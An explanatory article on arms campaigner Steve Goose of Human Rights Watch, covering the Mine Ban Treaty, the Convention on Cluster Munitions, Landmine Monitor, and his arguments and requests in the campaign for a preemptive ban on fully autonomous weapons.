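# Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and the campaign to ban killer robots

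## Who is Steve Goose, and what did he do in the landmine and cluster munition campaigns?

Stephen (Steve) Goose is an American arms campaigner who directed the Arms Division of Human Rights Watch (HRW) from 2002 to April 2024. HRW is a New York-based organization that investigates abuses in war and peace. Goose helped win the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which outlaw weapons many armies had long used. In 2012, he and HRW co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which set out to win a third ban by much the same method. Killer robots, or fully autonomous weapons, are weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once started.

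Before the treaties, Goose worked as a congressional staffer and as a researcher at the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank. He joined HRW in 1993, according to his HRW staff page, *Stephen Goose*. HRW has since merged the Arms Division into a larger Crisis, Conflict, and Arms Division, where Goose became arms campaigns director. His page still listed him under that title in September 2025. By June 2026, Verity Coyle, a deputy director, oversaw the merged division's work on mines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons, according to HRW's *Verity Coyle*.

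### The forum that both campaigns left

Both treaties grew out of failed talks in the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that now has 128 member states. Most of its rules about weapons are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, and a state that joins must accept at least two protocols of its choice. Members decide by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision.

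Because the CCW works by consensus, it can pass only a text that its most reluctant member will tolerate. If some members want to ban a weapon and others want to restrict it, the few who want no new rule can block both. A government that stocks a weapon can therefore veto limits on its own arsenal. Goose (2007), in *The Oslo process*, wrote that the CCW likes to "go slow and aim low" and that its consensus rules guarantee that the weakest position wins.

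Even under the consensus rule, CCW members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 and adopted a protocol in 2003 on clearing the unexploded munitions that wars leave behind. Goose worked on both. But the members never agreed to give up a weapon that large armies already held in large numbers and meant to keep using. Goose continued to speak at the CCW after the landmine campaign had given up on it, including in November 2014, when he addressed a meeting on mines for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (2014).

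### The Ottawa Process, 1996 to 1997

An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or civilian, touches it or comes near it, and it stays dangerous for decades after a war. In October 1992, six organizations, including HRW, formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) to demand a complete ban. Some biographies, including Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Stephen Goose*, name Goose as a co-founder alongside HRW. But HRW didn't hire him until 1993, so the credit seems to belong to the organization.

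The campaign first sought a ban through the CCW. A review conference there ended on 3 May 1996 with a revised protocol that still allowed armies to use mines, but required them to be detectable and, if laid outside marked and monitored areas, to self-destruct. Goose later argued that the protocol had made things worse, because China, India, Pakistan and Russia increased production of mines that met the new specifications.

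During that conference, the ICBL asked governments that favored a ban to identify themselves as a group. They met the campaigners three times in Geneva, and at the third meeting Canada offered to host a gathering in October to plan a way forward. The coalition's coordinator, Jody Williams (1999), wrote in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* that Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, used the October gathering to challenge the delegates to negotiate a simple ban treaty within one year. By her account, even the governments most committed to a ban were horrified, but they could hardly refuse because they had just signed a declaration in favor of one. This began the Ottawa Process, in which states that already wanted a ban led negotiations outside the CCW.

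A year of conferences followed, some to draft the text and many more to recruit governments. Formal negotiations opened in Oslo in September 1997 and lasted three weeks. The rules did not require consensus, and the campaigners attended the talks and could comment on each proposal as it came. A photograph in Williams's article shows Goose, Williams and their colleague Mary Wareham working on responses to the draft treaty. Human Rights Watch (2011) recalled that some delegations had arrived with crippling amendments, and that the campaigners privately feared the whole effort might collapse, but the text grew stronger during the talks. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, and it obliges states to clear mined land and help survivors.

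Eighty-nine states adopted the treaty in September. In October the Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to the ICBL and Williams, and in December 122 states signed. HRW attributes much of the increase to the prize, which suddenly got campaigners into meetings with ministers and heads of state. That is plausible, but lobbying for signatures was already under way, and nobody can separate the two effects. The United States, Russia and China did not sign.

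It is harder to say exactly which offices Goose held. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) was a deliberately loose coalition with no central office in its early years. The HRW staff page lists him as its chair from 1997 to 2024, but the coalition's own *ICBL Statement in the High Level Segment* (2014) gives his title as head of delegation. According to an author biography at the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, he led the ICBL's delegation to every meeting of the treaty from 1998 until about 2008. HRW also chaired the ICBL's Treaty Working Group, which planned the coalition's strategy on the treaty and on other forums, including the CCW. His long service as the coalition's chief spokesman in treaty meetings is well documented, but the title of chair comes from HRW's own account.

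### The Oslo Process, 2006 to 2008

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small submunitions over a wide area. Many fail to explode on impact and lie in fields and gardens, much like mines. HRW called for a global moratorium on their use in December 1999, after NATO dropped them on Kosovo and Serbia. In November 2003, groups from the landmine movement launched the Cluster Munition Coalition. Goose was its co-chair by November 2007. The coalition's *Campaigners Call For A Comprehensive Ban On Cluster Bombs* (May 2008) lists him and Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid as co-chairs.

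Events followed much the same course as in the 1990s. For three years the coalition pressed the CCW to act, but most members would agree only to technical discussions. Then, in July and August 2006, Israel fired about four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, by the UN's estimate, and as many as one million did not explode. At the CCW review conference that November, 26 states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement, but others, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, rejected it. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start its own negotiations.

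Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* describes what happened next. Norway gathered a small core group that included Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. In February 2007, 46 of the 49 states at a conference in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase left open whether any cluster munition was acceptable, and negotiations over the next fifteen months were largely about that question. The core group revised its draft after meetings in Lima and Vienna. At Wellington in February 2008, some governments proposed amendments to weaken it. The organizers left the draft unchanged, put the amendments in an attached compendium, and required any state that wanted full rights in the final talks in Dublin to accept the draft as the starting point. Changing the draft in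 Dublin required a two-thirds majority, whereas in the CCW a single government could keep a ban out of a text. The Dublin talks never came to a vote, but delegates knew that one was possible.

The campaigners brought evidence as well as pressure to the argument over exceptions. Several European governments wanted to exempt submunitions that destroy themselves if they fail to explode, and manufacturers claimed that more than 99 percent of these worked. Norwegian People's Aid, a Norwegian defense research institute and a private weapons expert examined how one such type, the Israeli M85, had performed in Lebanon, and found that about 10 percent had failed. This made it difficult to defend a technical exemption based on test results.

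The United States, which did not take part in the negotiations, had a different objection. Its delegates told the CCW in 2007 that cluster munitions were legitimate weapons when used properly, and that without them armies would have to fire many times more ordinary shells for the same effect, perhaps killing more civilians. In *Cluster Munitions*, an article of January 2008, Goose conceded that an army could in principle use these weapons lawfully, but replied that armies had broken the law with them in every well-documented conflict. That answers the claim about proper use, but not really the claim about substitutes, which depends on what commanders would fire instead.

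Speaking for the Cluster Munition Coalition (2008), Goose opened the Dublin conference with eight demands, and the treaty that 107 states adopted on 30 May met the most important of them. It contains no blanket exception for self-destructing submunitions and no transition period during which members could keep using banned weapons. He did less well on other points. States may keep a limited number of cluster munitions for training, which he had opposed, and they may ask for more time to destroy their stocks. The treaty needed 30 ratifications to take effect, rather than the 20 he had asked for. Its definition leaves out weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself. Article 21 allows members to join military operations with allies that still use cluster munitions. At the closing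 press conference, Goose called that article vague and politically motivated, though he thought the text as a whole exceeded almost all expectations (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2008).

In his account for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research body, John Borrie credits the outcome to a group of small and medium-sized states working with the UN, the Red Cross and the coalition. Goose gave much the same account himself. He was one of the coalition's leaders, and the coalition was one partner in a process that depended on Norway and its core group to convene and steer it.

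### Landmine Monitor

Unlike most arms control treaties between rivals, the Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate. Members must report each year on their stockpiles, mined areas and other matters, and they settle doubts mainly by asking one another. Somebody outside government had to check whether the reports were true, and in June 1998 the ICBL decided to do it. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor calls Goose the "intellectual architect" of the scheme. Wareham, then also at HRW, coordinated the research.

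The monitoring system consists of a network of researchers, a central database and an annual report. For the first report, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 1999* (1999), more than eighty researchers gathered information in over 100 countries, most of them working in the country they covered. Five member groups ran the project, with HRW as lead agency. The 1,100-page report covered mine use, production, trade, stockpiles, clearance and help for survivors in every country, including those outside the treaty. A committee of member organizations reviews the drafts. Governments do not write the public record, but the Monitor invites them to clarify or correct it. It describes its approach as critical but constructive. The project later began monitoring the cluster munition treaty too.

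The Monitor cannot enter depots or punish anyone, and its researchers belong to a movement that wants the treaty to succeed. Its sponsors have still criticized the treaty's members. Speaking for the ICBL in 2014, Goose cited Yemen's admission that its forces had laid mines. He also cited missed deadlines for clearance and destruction, and mines that governments kept for training but did not use for it. He had already pointed to the unused training mines in 2008, when he argued against a similar allowance for cluster munitions. His claims of success should be treated with more caution. In the 2014 speech, he compared an estimate of 26,000 people killed or injured each year around 1999 with fewer than 4,000 on record. The true fall may be smaller, because the earlier number is an estimate of all casualties while the later one includes only known casualties.

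### The rules he drew from the two campaigns

Goose called this way of working "a new form of diplomacy". It is now called humanitarian disarmament, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2025), in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"*, define as a people-centered approach to governing weapons that aims to reduce the suffering they cause. Goose wrote about its method while the Oslo Process was under way, in *Banning Landmines* (2008), which he edited with Williams and Wareham. He wrote or co-wrote four of the book's chapters, including one on compliance and one, with Williams, on whether the Ottawa Process offers a lasting model.

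One of his practical rules is that campaigners, who supply the evidence and the urgency, need a few governments to call the meetings. In the Harvard Gazette's *One win against weapons could fuel another* (2018), a report of a panel at Harvard Law School, he recalled that the landmine campaigners and their core group of governments spoke every day. He also recommended a single catchphrase that everyone repeats. He would open participation to any state that shares the aim and exclude those that want to block it.

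His rule that negotiators should not weaken a treaty to attract more members is more contentious. Diplomats tend to assume that they must trade one against the other. Goose argued that reluctant states would only use weak terms as a starting point for weaker ones, whereas most governments would accept strong terms in time. For the same reason, he rejected the popular idea that the CCW and the Oslo Process could complement each other, with the CCW for cautious states and the Oslo Process for bold ones. He thought governments would take a weak rule alongside a ban as a sign that the weapon was still respectable. Supporters of the CCW replied that the biggest users and producers would negotiate only there. Goose answered that about half of the world's producers and stockpilers of cluster munitions had already joined the Oslo talks.

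Goose was equally strict about exceptions. He argued that negotiators should start by assuming that every version of the weapon causes unacceptable harm, and that a government that wants to keep one should have to prove otherwise. Weapons with little or no record in combat would therefore be banned by default.

All of this depends on stigmatization, which means making a weapon so disreputable that even states outside the treaty avoid it. Without it, a ban that the United States, Russia and China refuse to sign would look weak. Goose's best evidence was that in 2007 only two governments were laying antipersonnel mines, although 40 had not joined the treaty. The figure fits his theory, but it doesn't show how many of the others held back because of the treaty and how many had no war in which to use mines. The restraint has also been less durable than he expected, even among members. Abramson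 (2026) reported in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that Finland and Poland were due to follow.

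## Why did he want a ban before the weapons existed?

The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions could point to people those weapons had already maimed. Fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, so Goose had to argue from what they would probably do. In 2015 he made the case twice to people who might build the technology. In January he spoke to AI researchers in Austin, Texas, and HRW published the text as *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*. Later that year he wrote "The Case for Banning Killer Robots" for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Both texts call for a treaty against developing, producing or using the weapons.

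### The objections

In the speech, Goose called the moral objection "perhaps the most powerful". Many people think it is wrong to let a machine decide who dies, in war or in policing. Machines also lack compassion, which he regarded as a key check on killing. The magazine article begins with arms races because many AI researchers had focused on them, but Goose hadn't changed his ranking. In April 2015 he told the CCW that ethical and moral concerns came "perhaps first and foremost".

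The moral objection differs from the others because better engineering cannot meet it. A robot that never hit a civilian would still be deciding whom to kill. But the objection persuades only those who share it, and Goose admitted that not everyone did. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015) records that Canada asked, at the April meeting, about the dignity of people whose lives such weapons might save. Human Rights Watch took up the moral question in *Making the Case* (2016), a set of replies to sixteen objections that Bonnie Docherty wrote and Goose helped edit. It cites Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, who held that no other consideration could justify using a morally unacceptable weapon, however well it performed. His position is consistent, but it asserts without argument that the moral concern outweighs the lives that might be saved.

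Goose looked to the Martens Clause to give this moral reaction legal force. Under the clause, which dates from 1899, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. He thought fully autonomous weapons would probably fail both tests, because most people he met recoiled from the idea. HRW also cited a 2015 survey of 1,002 people in 54 countries, in which 56 percent opposed developing and using the weapons and 67 percent wanted an international ban. More people supported a ban than opposed the weapons, which suggests that the answers depended on the question. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon or only guide the reading of other rules. Greece disliked the weapons but told the April meeting that it doubted the clause was enough to produce a new treaty.

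Goose also objected that the weapons would break international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The law requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians (distinction) and to hold back if the expected civilian harm outweighs the military gain (proportionality). Distinction often requires judging a stranger's intentions. Proportionality depends on context, and a small change in the facts can change whether an attack is lawful. The usual test is whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack, and HRW doubted that programmers could supply that judgment in advance for situations nobody had foreseen. Goose was more careful with this objection than with his others, and told the researchers that nobody could predict what technology might produce many years on. If the case for a ban relied on this objection alone, it would weaken as the machines improved.

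Roboticist Ronald Arkin disputed the legal objection in a counterpoint published alongside Goose's article in Communications of the ACM. He compared robots with real soldiers, who regularly kill civilians through anger, error or stress. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, he argued, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It might also avoid the human tendency to interpret new information to fit expectations, which contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin wanted robots used only for limited tasks, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, with soldiers still present. He preferred to use them in wars between states rather than in counterinsurgencies, where they would encounter more civilians. He supported a moratorium until researchers knew whether the humanitarian benefit was real, but thought a ban would give up on that benefit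 too soon.

HRW replied that emotions also protect civilians, because soldiers feel compassion and may refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd. Its better reply was that weapons under human control can already offer much of the same precision and keep soldiers out of danger. Arkin compared a robot with an unaided soldier, but a government could also choose a robot with a person in charge. A person can't stay in charge, though, when an attack comes too fast to react to or the enemy cuts the radio link. HRW answered the problem of speed by pointing to automatic missile defenses, which follow a programmed sequence in a structured setting. It said only that a weapon that lost its link might choose badly with nobody able to override it. That restates the objection to autonomous weapons without solving the problem of lost links, which would matter a great deal to an army facing a capable enemy.

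It would also be hard to hold anyone accountable for a robot's unlawful attack. A robot cannot form criminal intent, and a court cannot usefully punish it. Its commander may not have ordered or foreseen the attack, and its programmer may not have foreseen it either. Commanders can be liable for crimes by subordinates that they should have known about and prevented, but a malfunction is not a crime. Governments and their contractors would often be immune from victims' lawsuits.

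Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American legal scholars, argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that it would be wrong to give up a real reduction in battlefield harm just so there is always a human to blame. Human Rights Watch answered that accountability deters crimes and gives victims redress, and that the law already requires it. But it also said a ban treaty could make violators answer for what their weapons did. A treaty that allowed the weapons could put similar liability on the officer who deployed them. The accountability gap is therefore a good reason for new law, but not clearly a reason to prefer a ban.

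Goose also feared an arms race. If one country fielded the weapons, others would feel they had to follow. Autocrats and armed groups could then acquire them, and leaders who had to risk fewer soldiers might go to war more readily. The article quotes an open letter of July 2015 in which more than 1,000 AI professionals and others called such a race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power went ahead. The same competition makes a ban harder to get, because each power has to trust its rivals to give up the weapons too.

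Goose spent the least time on technical failure. He told the AI researchers that he was short of time and that many of them probably thought the problems could be solved. *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, his 2014 article in Ethik und Militär, lists causes of failure that the US Defense Department had identified, including coding errors, jamming, cyberattacks and unexpected battlefield situations. In both 2015 texts he kept the problem of combat between robots, in which each side can test its own machine but not how it will interact with the enemy's.

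### What he would and would not ban

Goose did not oppose military robots or partial autonomy, which he thought could have military and even humanitarian advantages. He excluded drones from his proposed ban because a person decides when they fire. He also excluded systems he called precursors, such as the American X-47B aircraft and South Korea's sentry robot, but wanted governments to examine how people controlled them.

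He would have banned research only if the technology could be used for nothing except fully autonomous weapons, or if its developers explicitly intended it for them. Little software would meet the first condition, since a program that recognizes tanks works just as well in a weapon with a human operator. The ban would therefore depend mostly on the second condition, which a government could evade by not disclosing its intentions. HRW accepted that the research ban might be narrow, but it would at least stop member states from openly commissioning such a weapon.

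Goose thought negotiators should settle the exact definition last. Human Rights Watch (HRW) noted that states had settled the definitions of antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions only in the final negotiations. The comparison is limited because those negotiators argued over which versions of a familiar weapon to exempt, whereas delegates discussing autonomy disagreed about whether the weapon existed. At the April 2015 meeting, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that weapons already in service could select targets without human intervention. The definition was still an issue in January 2026, when HRW's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) put the description of the weapons first among its comments on a draft text.

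### Is a duty of human control the same as a ban?

Goose also wanted the treaty to require meaningful human control, which means that a person must truly decide on targets and attacks. Human Rights Watch (2015) told the April meeting, in a statement that shares some wording with his article, that "if you require meaningful human control, you are banning fully autonomous weapons". Wareham's report made the same claim for the campaign, that forbidding the weapons has the same result as obliging states to keep human control.

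This is true if a fully autonomous weapon is defined as one that attacks without meaningful human control. But on Goose's usual definition, a weapon is fully autonomous if nobody intervenes once it is started. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy any tank it finds in an empty stretch of desert over the next twenty minutes. Goose's definition covers this weapon, so his treaty would ban it. But it is debatable whether the commander has meaningful control. Israel told the April meeting that people exercise judgment when they design, test and decide to use a weapon. HRW said that people must control each individual attack. The duty of control would forbid the desert weapon only if HRW's view is right.

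The duty of control can also cover weapons that the ban would not. In a 2012 interview reproduced in Truthout's *Killer Robots*, Goose discussed a Samsung sentry robot whose operator could override it. He said it was not yet fully autonomous, but thought an operator was unlikely to overrule it. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover that robot, but a strict duty of control might. The duty is weaker in another respect, because a rule about how armies attack does not stop them from building and storing a weapon.

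Governments evidently did not treat requiring meaningful human control as equivalent to a ban. In the opening debate, 18 of the 32 states that spoke showed interest in meaningful human control, but only Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan urged a ban. France called the concept too vague. An essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania treats it as a source of rules for the permissible use of autonomous weapons, nearly the opposite of what HRW wanted. HRW's own position later changed. In March 2023, Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for a prohibition on systems that "inherently lack meaningful human control". That May, it cited growing support for combining prohibitions with regulations as a sign of progress. Such a treaty presupposes that some autonomous weapons can remain under human control, a possibility Goose's equation excluded.

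### Why not regulate the weapons?

Some critics wanted to limit the weapons to places with few civilians, such as deserts or the deep sea. Goose thought such limits would fail once armies had the weapons, because commanders under pressure would be tempted to use them elsewhere. HRW's best evidence was cluster munitions, which armies had fired into populated areas even though defenders of the munitions talked of lone targets in empty deserts. HRW added that a ban would be easier to enforce, because any use would be a violation, so nobody would have to study each attack. Goose also expected a ban to stigmatize the weapon more effectively than limits would.

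Anderson and Waxman thought existing law could adapt as the technology developed, helped by national reviews of new weapons and standards agreed over time. They did not want to rule out machines that might aim more precisely. HRW replied that fewer than thirty states were known to review new weapons, and that none was known to have published a decision rejecting one. Humanitarian law also governs the use of weapons, not their development. HRW argued that the weapons would probably be in service by the time governments agreed on standards. This is a strong answer to anyone who would rely on reviews alone, but a weaker one to the two scholars' other claim, that states with advanced weapons programs would not honor a ban.

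Goose's more general argument relied on the precautionary principle, under which governments need not wait for proof of harm before acting. He said nobody could prove that engineers would or would not solve the problems. He called the principle "directly applicable" and said it placed the burden of proof on those who wanted the weapons. HRW's 2016 report more modestly suggested adapting a rule from the 1992 Rio Declaration to weapons. The rule, which the report quoted, says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious environmental damage.

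The weak point in the precautionary argument is that HRW counted only the expense of negotiating and carrying out a treaty, which is small next to that of a war. If Arkin was right, a ban would also lead to the deaths of civilians whom more careful machines would have spared. That harm is uncertain too, and precaution alone isn't enough to decide which uncertain harm matters more. Goose's stronger point was that a mistaken ban would be easier to correct than a mistaken decision to allow the weapons. States can lift a ban later, but they would struggle to recall a cheap weapon that had already spread.

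### The blinding laser precedent

Goose's main evidence that governments would ban a weapon in advance was the CCW's fourth protocol, adopted on 13 October 1995 and in force since July 1998. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It does not forbid other military lasers, including those that blind someone by accident. When CCW members adopted it, the United States and China had prototypes of blinding lasers, but no army had fielded any.

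The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began the groundwork in 1989 with a series of expert meetings. It later ran a publicity campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. In September 1995 Human Rights Watch (HRW) published a report on the Chinese and American programs and called for a ban. It also addressed the conference that adopted the protocol. HRW's November 2015 paper *Precedent for Preemption* credits the outcome partly to outreach by HRW, the ICRC and national Red Cross societies. An author biography of Goose calls his role "instrumental". HRW clearly took part, but the ICRC had started work on the problem years before HRW's report.

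The United States, which had invested in the technology, at first opposed a ban. It then told the conference that it would join the emerging consensus if the protocol left it free to use lasers for targeting, range-finding and disabling optical equipment. The ICRC's experts had warned that rich countries would keep their lead for twenty or thirty years at most. According to Goose, governments came to see that their armed forces would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did. Washington's condition suggests that it was also willing to support the ban because it could keep the lasers it valued most.

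Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, replied to HRW in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), which listed twelve conditions that have helped weapons bans succeed. Blinding lasers met many of them. Armies understood what the lasers did and had other ways to achieve the same effect, such as lasers that dazzle temporarily, and the ban had a clear scope. For autonomous weapons, she thought only one condition, public campaigning, clearly favored a ban. Such weapons can react faster than people and work where people would die, and it would be hard to tell from outside whether a weapon had acted on its own. She still wanted new law, and thought states might regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not ban them.

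HRW had already conceded in its paper that autonomous weapons were a broad class and that, unlike blinding lasers, they might transform war. It argued that these differences made a ban more urgent, and it made much the same argument in 2016. That explains why states should want a ban, but it doesn't answer Crootof's question of whether they would accept one, because the features that make the weapons dangerous also make them hard to give up. The precedent is also narrower than Goose's proposal, since the protocol on blinding lasers does not forbid states to develop or produce them.

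### The exchange with Jensen

At the CCW in April 2015, two invited lawyers, Eric Talbot Jensen and William Boothby, said that existing law was sufficient and opposed a ban. Jensen recalled century-old proposals to ban submarines and the use of balloons as weapons platforms, which states had abandoned. In his *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Goose dismissed that history as irrelevant and told delegates to look at the past twenty years. He said military lawyers had called bans on mines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unachievable, and named Boothby as one who had said so about cluster munitions. Governments had adopted both bans anyway. He also said the laser ban had at first faced much stronger opposition than a ban on killer robots had so far.

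As Goose said, experts had wrongly called bans impossible. But he chose successful bans as his examples, just as Jensen chose failed ones, and an example's age has little bearing on whether it fits. Crootof grouped autonomous weapons with submarines because both give militaries something they cannot easily get otherwise. Mines and cluster munitions are a better answer to her argument than lasers, since many militaries gave them up after years of use, although the largest military powers did not. Goose also told the meeting that countries would agree on a comprehensive ban "in a matter of a few years". In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging governments to adopt a draft text.

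### Was the ban still preemptive?

Even in 2015 people disagreed about whether the weapons existed. Crootof wrote that they were already in use. CNAS had said that existing weapons could select targets, but three days later it told the same meeting that autonomous weapons "generally do not yet exist". In December 2021 an interviewer for Democracy Now! asked Goose about a report that an autonomous weapon had killed an Iranian nuclear scientist. He replied that systems with a great deal of autonomy existed, but not systems "that remove the human from the loop altogether".

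Whether a ban would have been preemptive depends on which definition of a fully autonomous weapon Goose meant. Under his usual one, "preemptive" was already doubtful in 2015, since such weapons were arguably in service. If the weapon must also lack any meaningful human control, the word could still apply, but the ban would leave out weapons that his usual definition includes. The moral and legal objections apply either way, because governments can ban a weapon after armies have used it, as they did with mines. But the laser precedent and his warning that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle work only if the ban comes before the weapons are in use, so each weapon fielded since then that chooses its own targets weakens those two arguments.

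## How did he help build the campaign, and what did he ask of governments?

Human Rights Watch came late to the subject. Scientists worried about armed robots had formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Jody Williams called for a ban in an April 2011 article, and Article 36, a small British group that works on weapons, did the same in March 2012. *"Lost" Causes* (2014), by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, describes how leading arms campaigners first passed over the issue and then adopted it. Carpenter argues that a few well-connected organizations act as gatekeepers, and that a cause rarely gets far until one of them takes it up. HRW was one of these organizations, so its decision to join probably helped the cause more than another warning from roboticists would have.

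### The founding and the division of labor

Wareham writes in *Passing the Baton* that in October 2012 HRW invited about a dozen activists to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. They met in New York on 19 October, and representatives of seven organizations agreed to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The next month HRW and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which the campaign called the first in-depth report on the weapons by a non-governmental organization. The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, a day after 60 people from 33 organizations met there to plan strategy. A steering committee of nine organizations made the campaign's decisions, according to its 2013 launch announcement.

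Goose can fairly be called a co-founder of the campaign, since he headed the HRW division behind it. Within that division, Mary Wareham did the daily organizing as the campaign's coordinator from its start until March 2021, and Bonnie Docherty led the research and wrote *Losing Humanity*. Goose was one of five principal spokespeople at the launch, assigned to speak about American policy and why a ban was "necessary and achievable." In her account of the founding, Wareham credits HRW and does not mention him.

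Wareham recalled that commentators mocked the campaign's name and called its goal unrealistic, but officials and serving officers asked why the campaign had taken so long to appear. In an April 2013 report, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, recommended a moratorium. Campaigners then pressed CCW members to hold a meeting on the weapons, and the members agreed that November. Goose had spent years criticizing the CCW, but he wanted its members to adopt a sixth protocol, modeled on their ban on blinding lasers.

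The first meeting, in May 2014, drew 87 countries. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican called for a ban, while American officials said talk of a ban or any other specific measure was "premature", according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*. The head of the American delegation complained that the debate still brought to mind humanoid machines in city streets, and said delegates should consider how the technology was likely to develop. Goose was encouraged that so many delegates had talked about meaningful human control.

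### His requests at the CCW

He was less pleased in November 2014, when members met to decide on the next year's work and argued over whether to hold four or five days of talks. Goose told them in his *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons, CCW Annual Meeting* that they should be choosing between two weeks and three. He asked for three to four weeks in 2016, and said that the CCW had never made progress on an issue with less time than that in a year. Cause and effect may run the other way, since governments are more likely to set aside a month for an issue they already mean to settle. To those who suggested sharing best practices, he replied that "the best practice is no acquisition and no use".

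In the same speech, Goose asked for parallel negotiations on incendiary weapons. An existing CCW protocol restricts them, but it covers only munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. This leaves out many that contain white phosphorus, which burns people just as badly. Its rules are also weaker for ground-fired weapons than for air-dropped ones. He pointed to the recent use of incendiary weapons in Syria and Ukraine and wanted members to reopen the protocol.

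He argued that the CCW could handle two subjects at once, recalling that its members had negotiated on blinding lasers and landmines together in the mid-1990s, and on explosive remnants of war and antivehicle mines from 2000 to 2003. These precedents are weaker than he suggested. The landmine talks produced the 1996 protocol that led his own movement to leave the CCW, and the talks on antivehicle mines produced no new protocol.

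The next round of talks ran from 13 to 17 April 2015. On the first day Human Rights Watch asked governments to write national policies endorsing a ban or, failing that, a moratorium. It noted that no government now admitted to wanting the weapons, though many militaries were moving toward greater autonomy. Goose answered Jensen and Boothby in the session on humanitarian law and set out his own plan at a campaign briefing on the last day.

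That speech to the delegates, Goose's *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event*, was much warmer than the one in November. He said it had been "a very good week". Only the United States and Israel had explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Britain and France had said several times that they did not plan to acquire them, but he was disappointed that they then called a new treaty unnecessary. Their position was a difficulty for the campaign, because it showed that a government could reject the weapons and still see no reason to bind itself.

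Goose wanted an expert group open to all states, with a formal mandate and an expectation that negotiations would follow. He wanted it to examine a ban and meaningful human control first. A few states preferred to discuss only transparency and national reviews of new weapons, but he said this would not be enough. He attached dates to his requests, so readers can compare them with what governments did.

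| Goose's request, April 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Members agree in November 2015 to set up a formal expert group | They agreed only to more informal talks. They approved the group in December 2016, and it first met in November 2017. |
| The group meets for three to four weeks in 2016 | Members held one week of informal talks in April 2016. The group had its first four-week year in 2021. |
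| The review conference in late 2016 agrees to start negotiations | It set up the expert group, without a mandate to negotiate. The review conferences of 2021 and 2026 did not start treaty negotiations either. |
| Members conclude Protocol VI, a comprehensive ban, within another one or two years | There is no protocol. The expert group will report in 2028. |

Governments set up the expert group a year later than Goose had asked, and granted the meeting time he wanted five years late. By his own rule, the four weeks of meetings in 2021 should have brought progress, but that year's talks ended without even a recommendation. Time had been short, but more meetings could not change the fact that a few governments did not want a treaty.

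The target date for a ban changed repeatedly. On 9 April 2018 Human Rights Watch asked the expert group for a mandate that November and a finished protocol by the end of 2019. It said more states, including Austria and a group of African states, had spoken that day for a binding agreement and a ban than for any other concrete outcome. But under the consensus rule, a majority could not open negotiations.

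HRW also described a success outside the talks. After KAIST, a South Korean research institute, announced AI projects with an arms manufacturer, many AI experts threatened to boycott the institute. KAIST promptly said it would not work toward lethal autonomous weapons. Stigma could evidently influence a research institute before any treaty existed, though armies are harder to shame than an institute that depends on foreign colleagues.

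### The break with the CCW in 2021

The CCW holds a major review conference about every five years. Before the one in December 2021, HRW and the Harvard clinic argued in a briefing paper, *Crunch Time* (Human Rights Watch, 2021), that if members could not agree there to negotiate a protocol, supporters of a treaty should begin work elsewhere. Gerry Simpson, an associate director in HRW's crisis and conflict division, said in its *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference* that the slow pace suited military powers that wanted to avoid regulation and lock in their technological lead.

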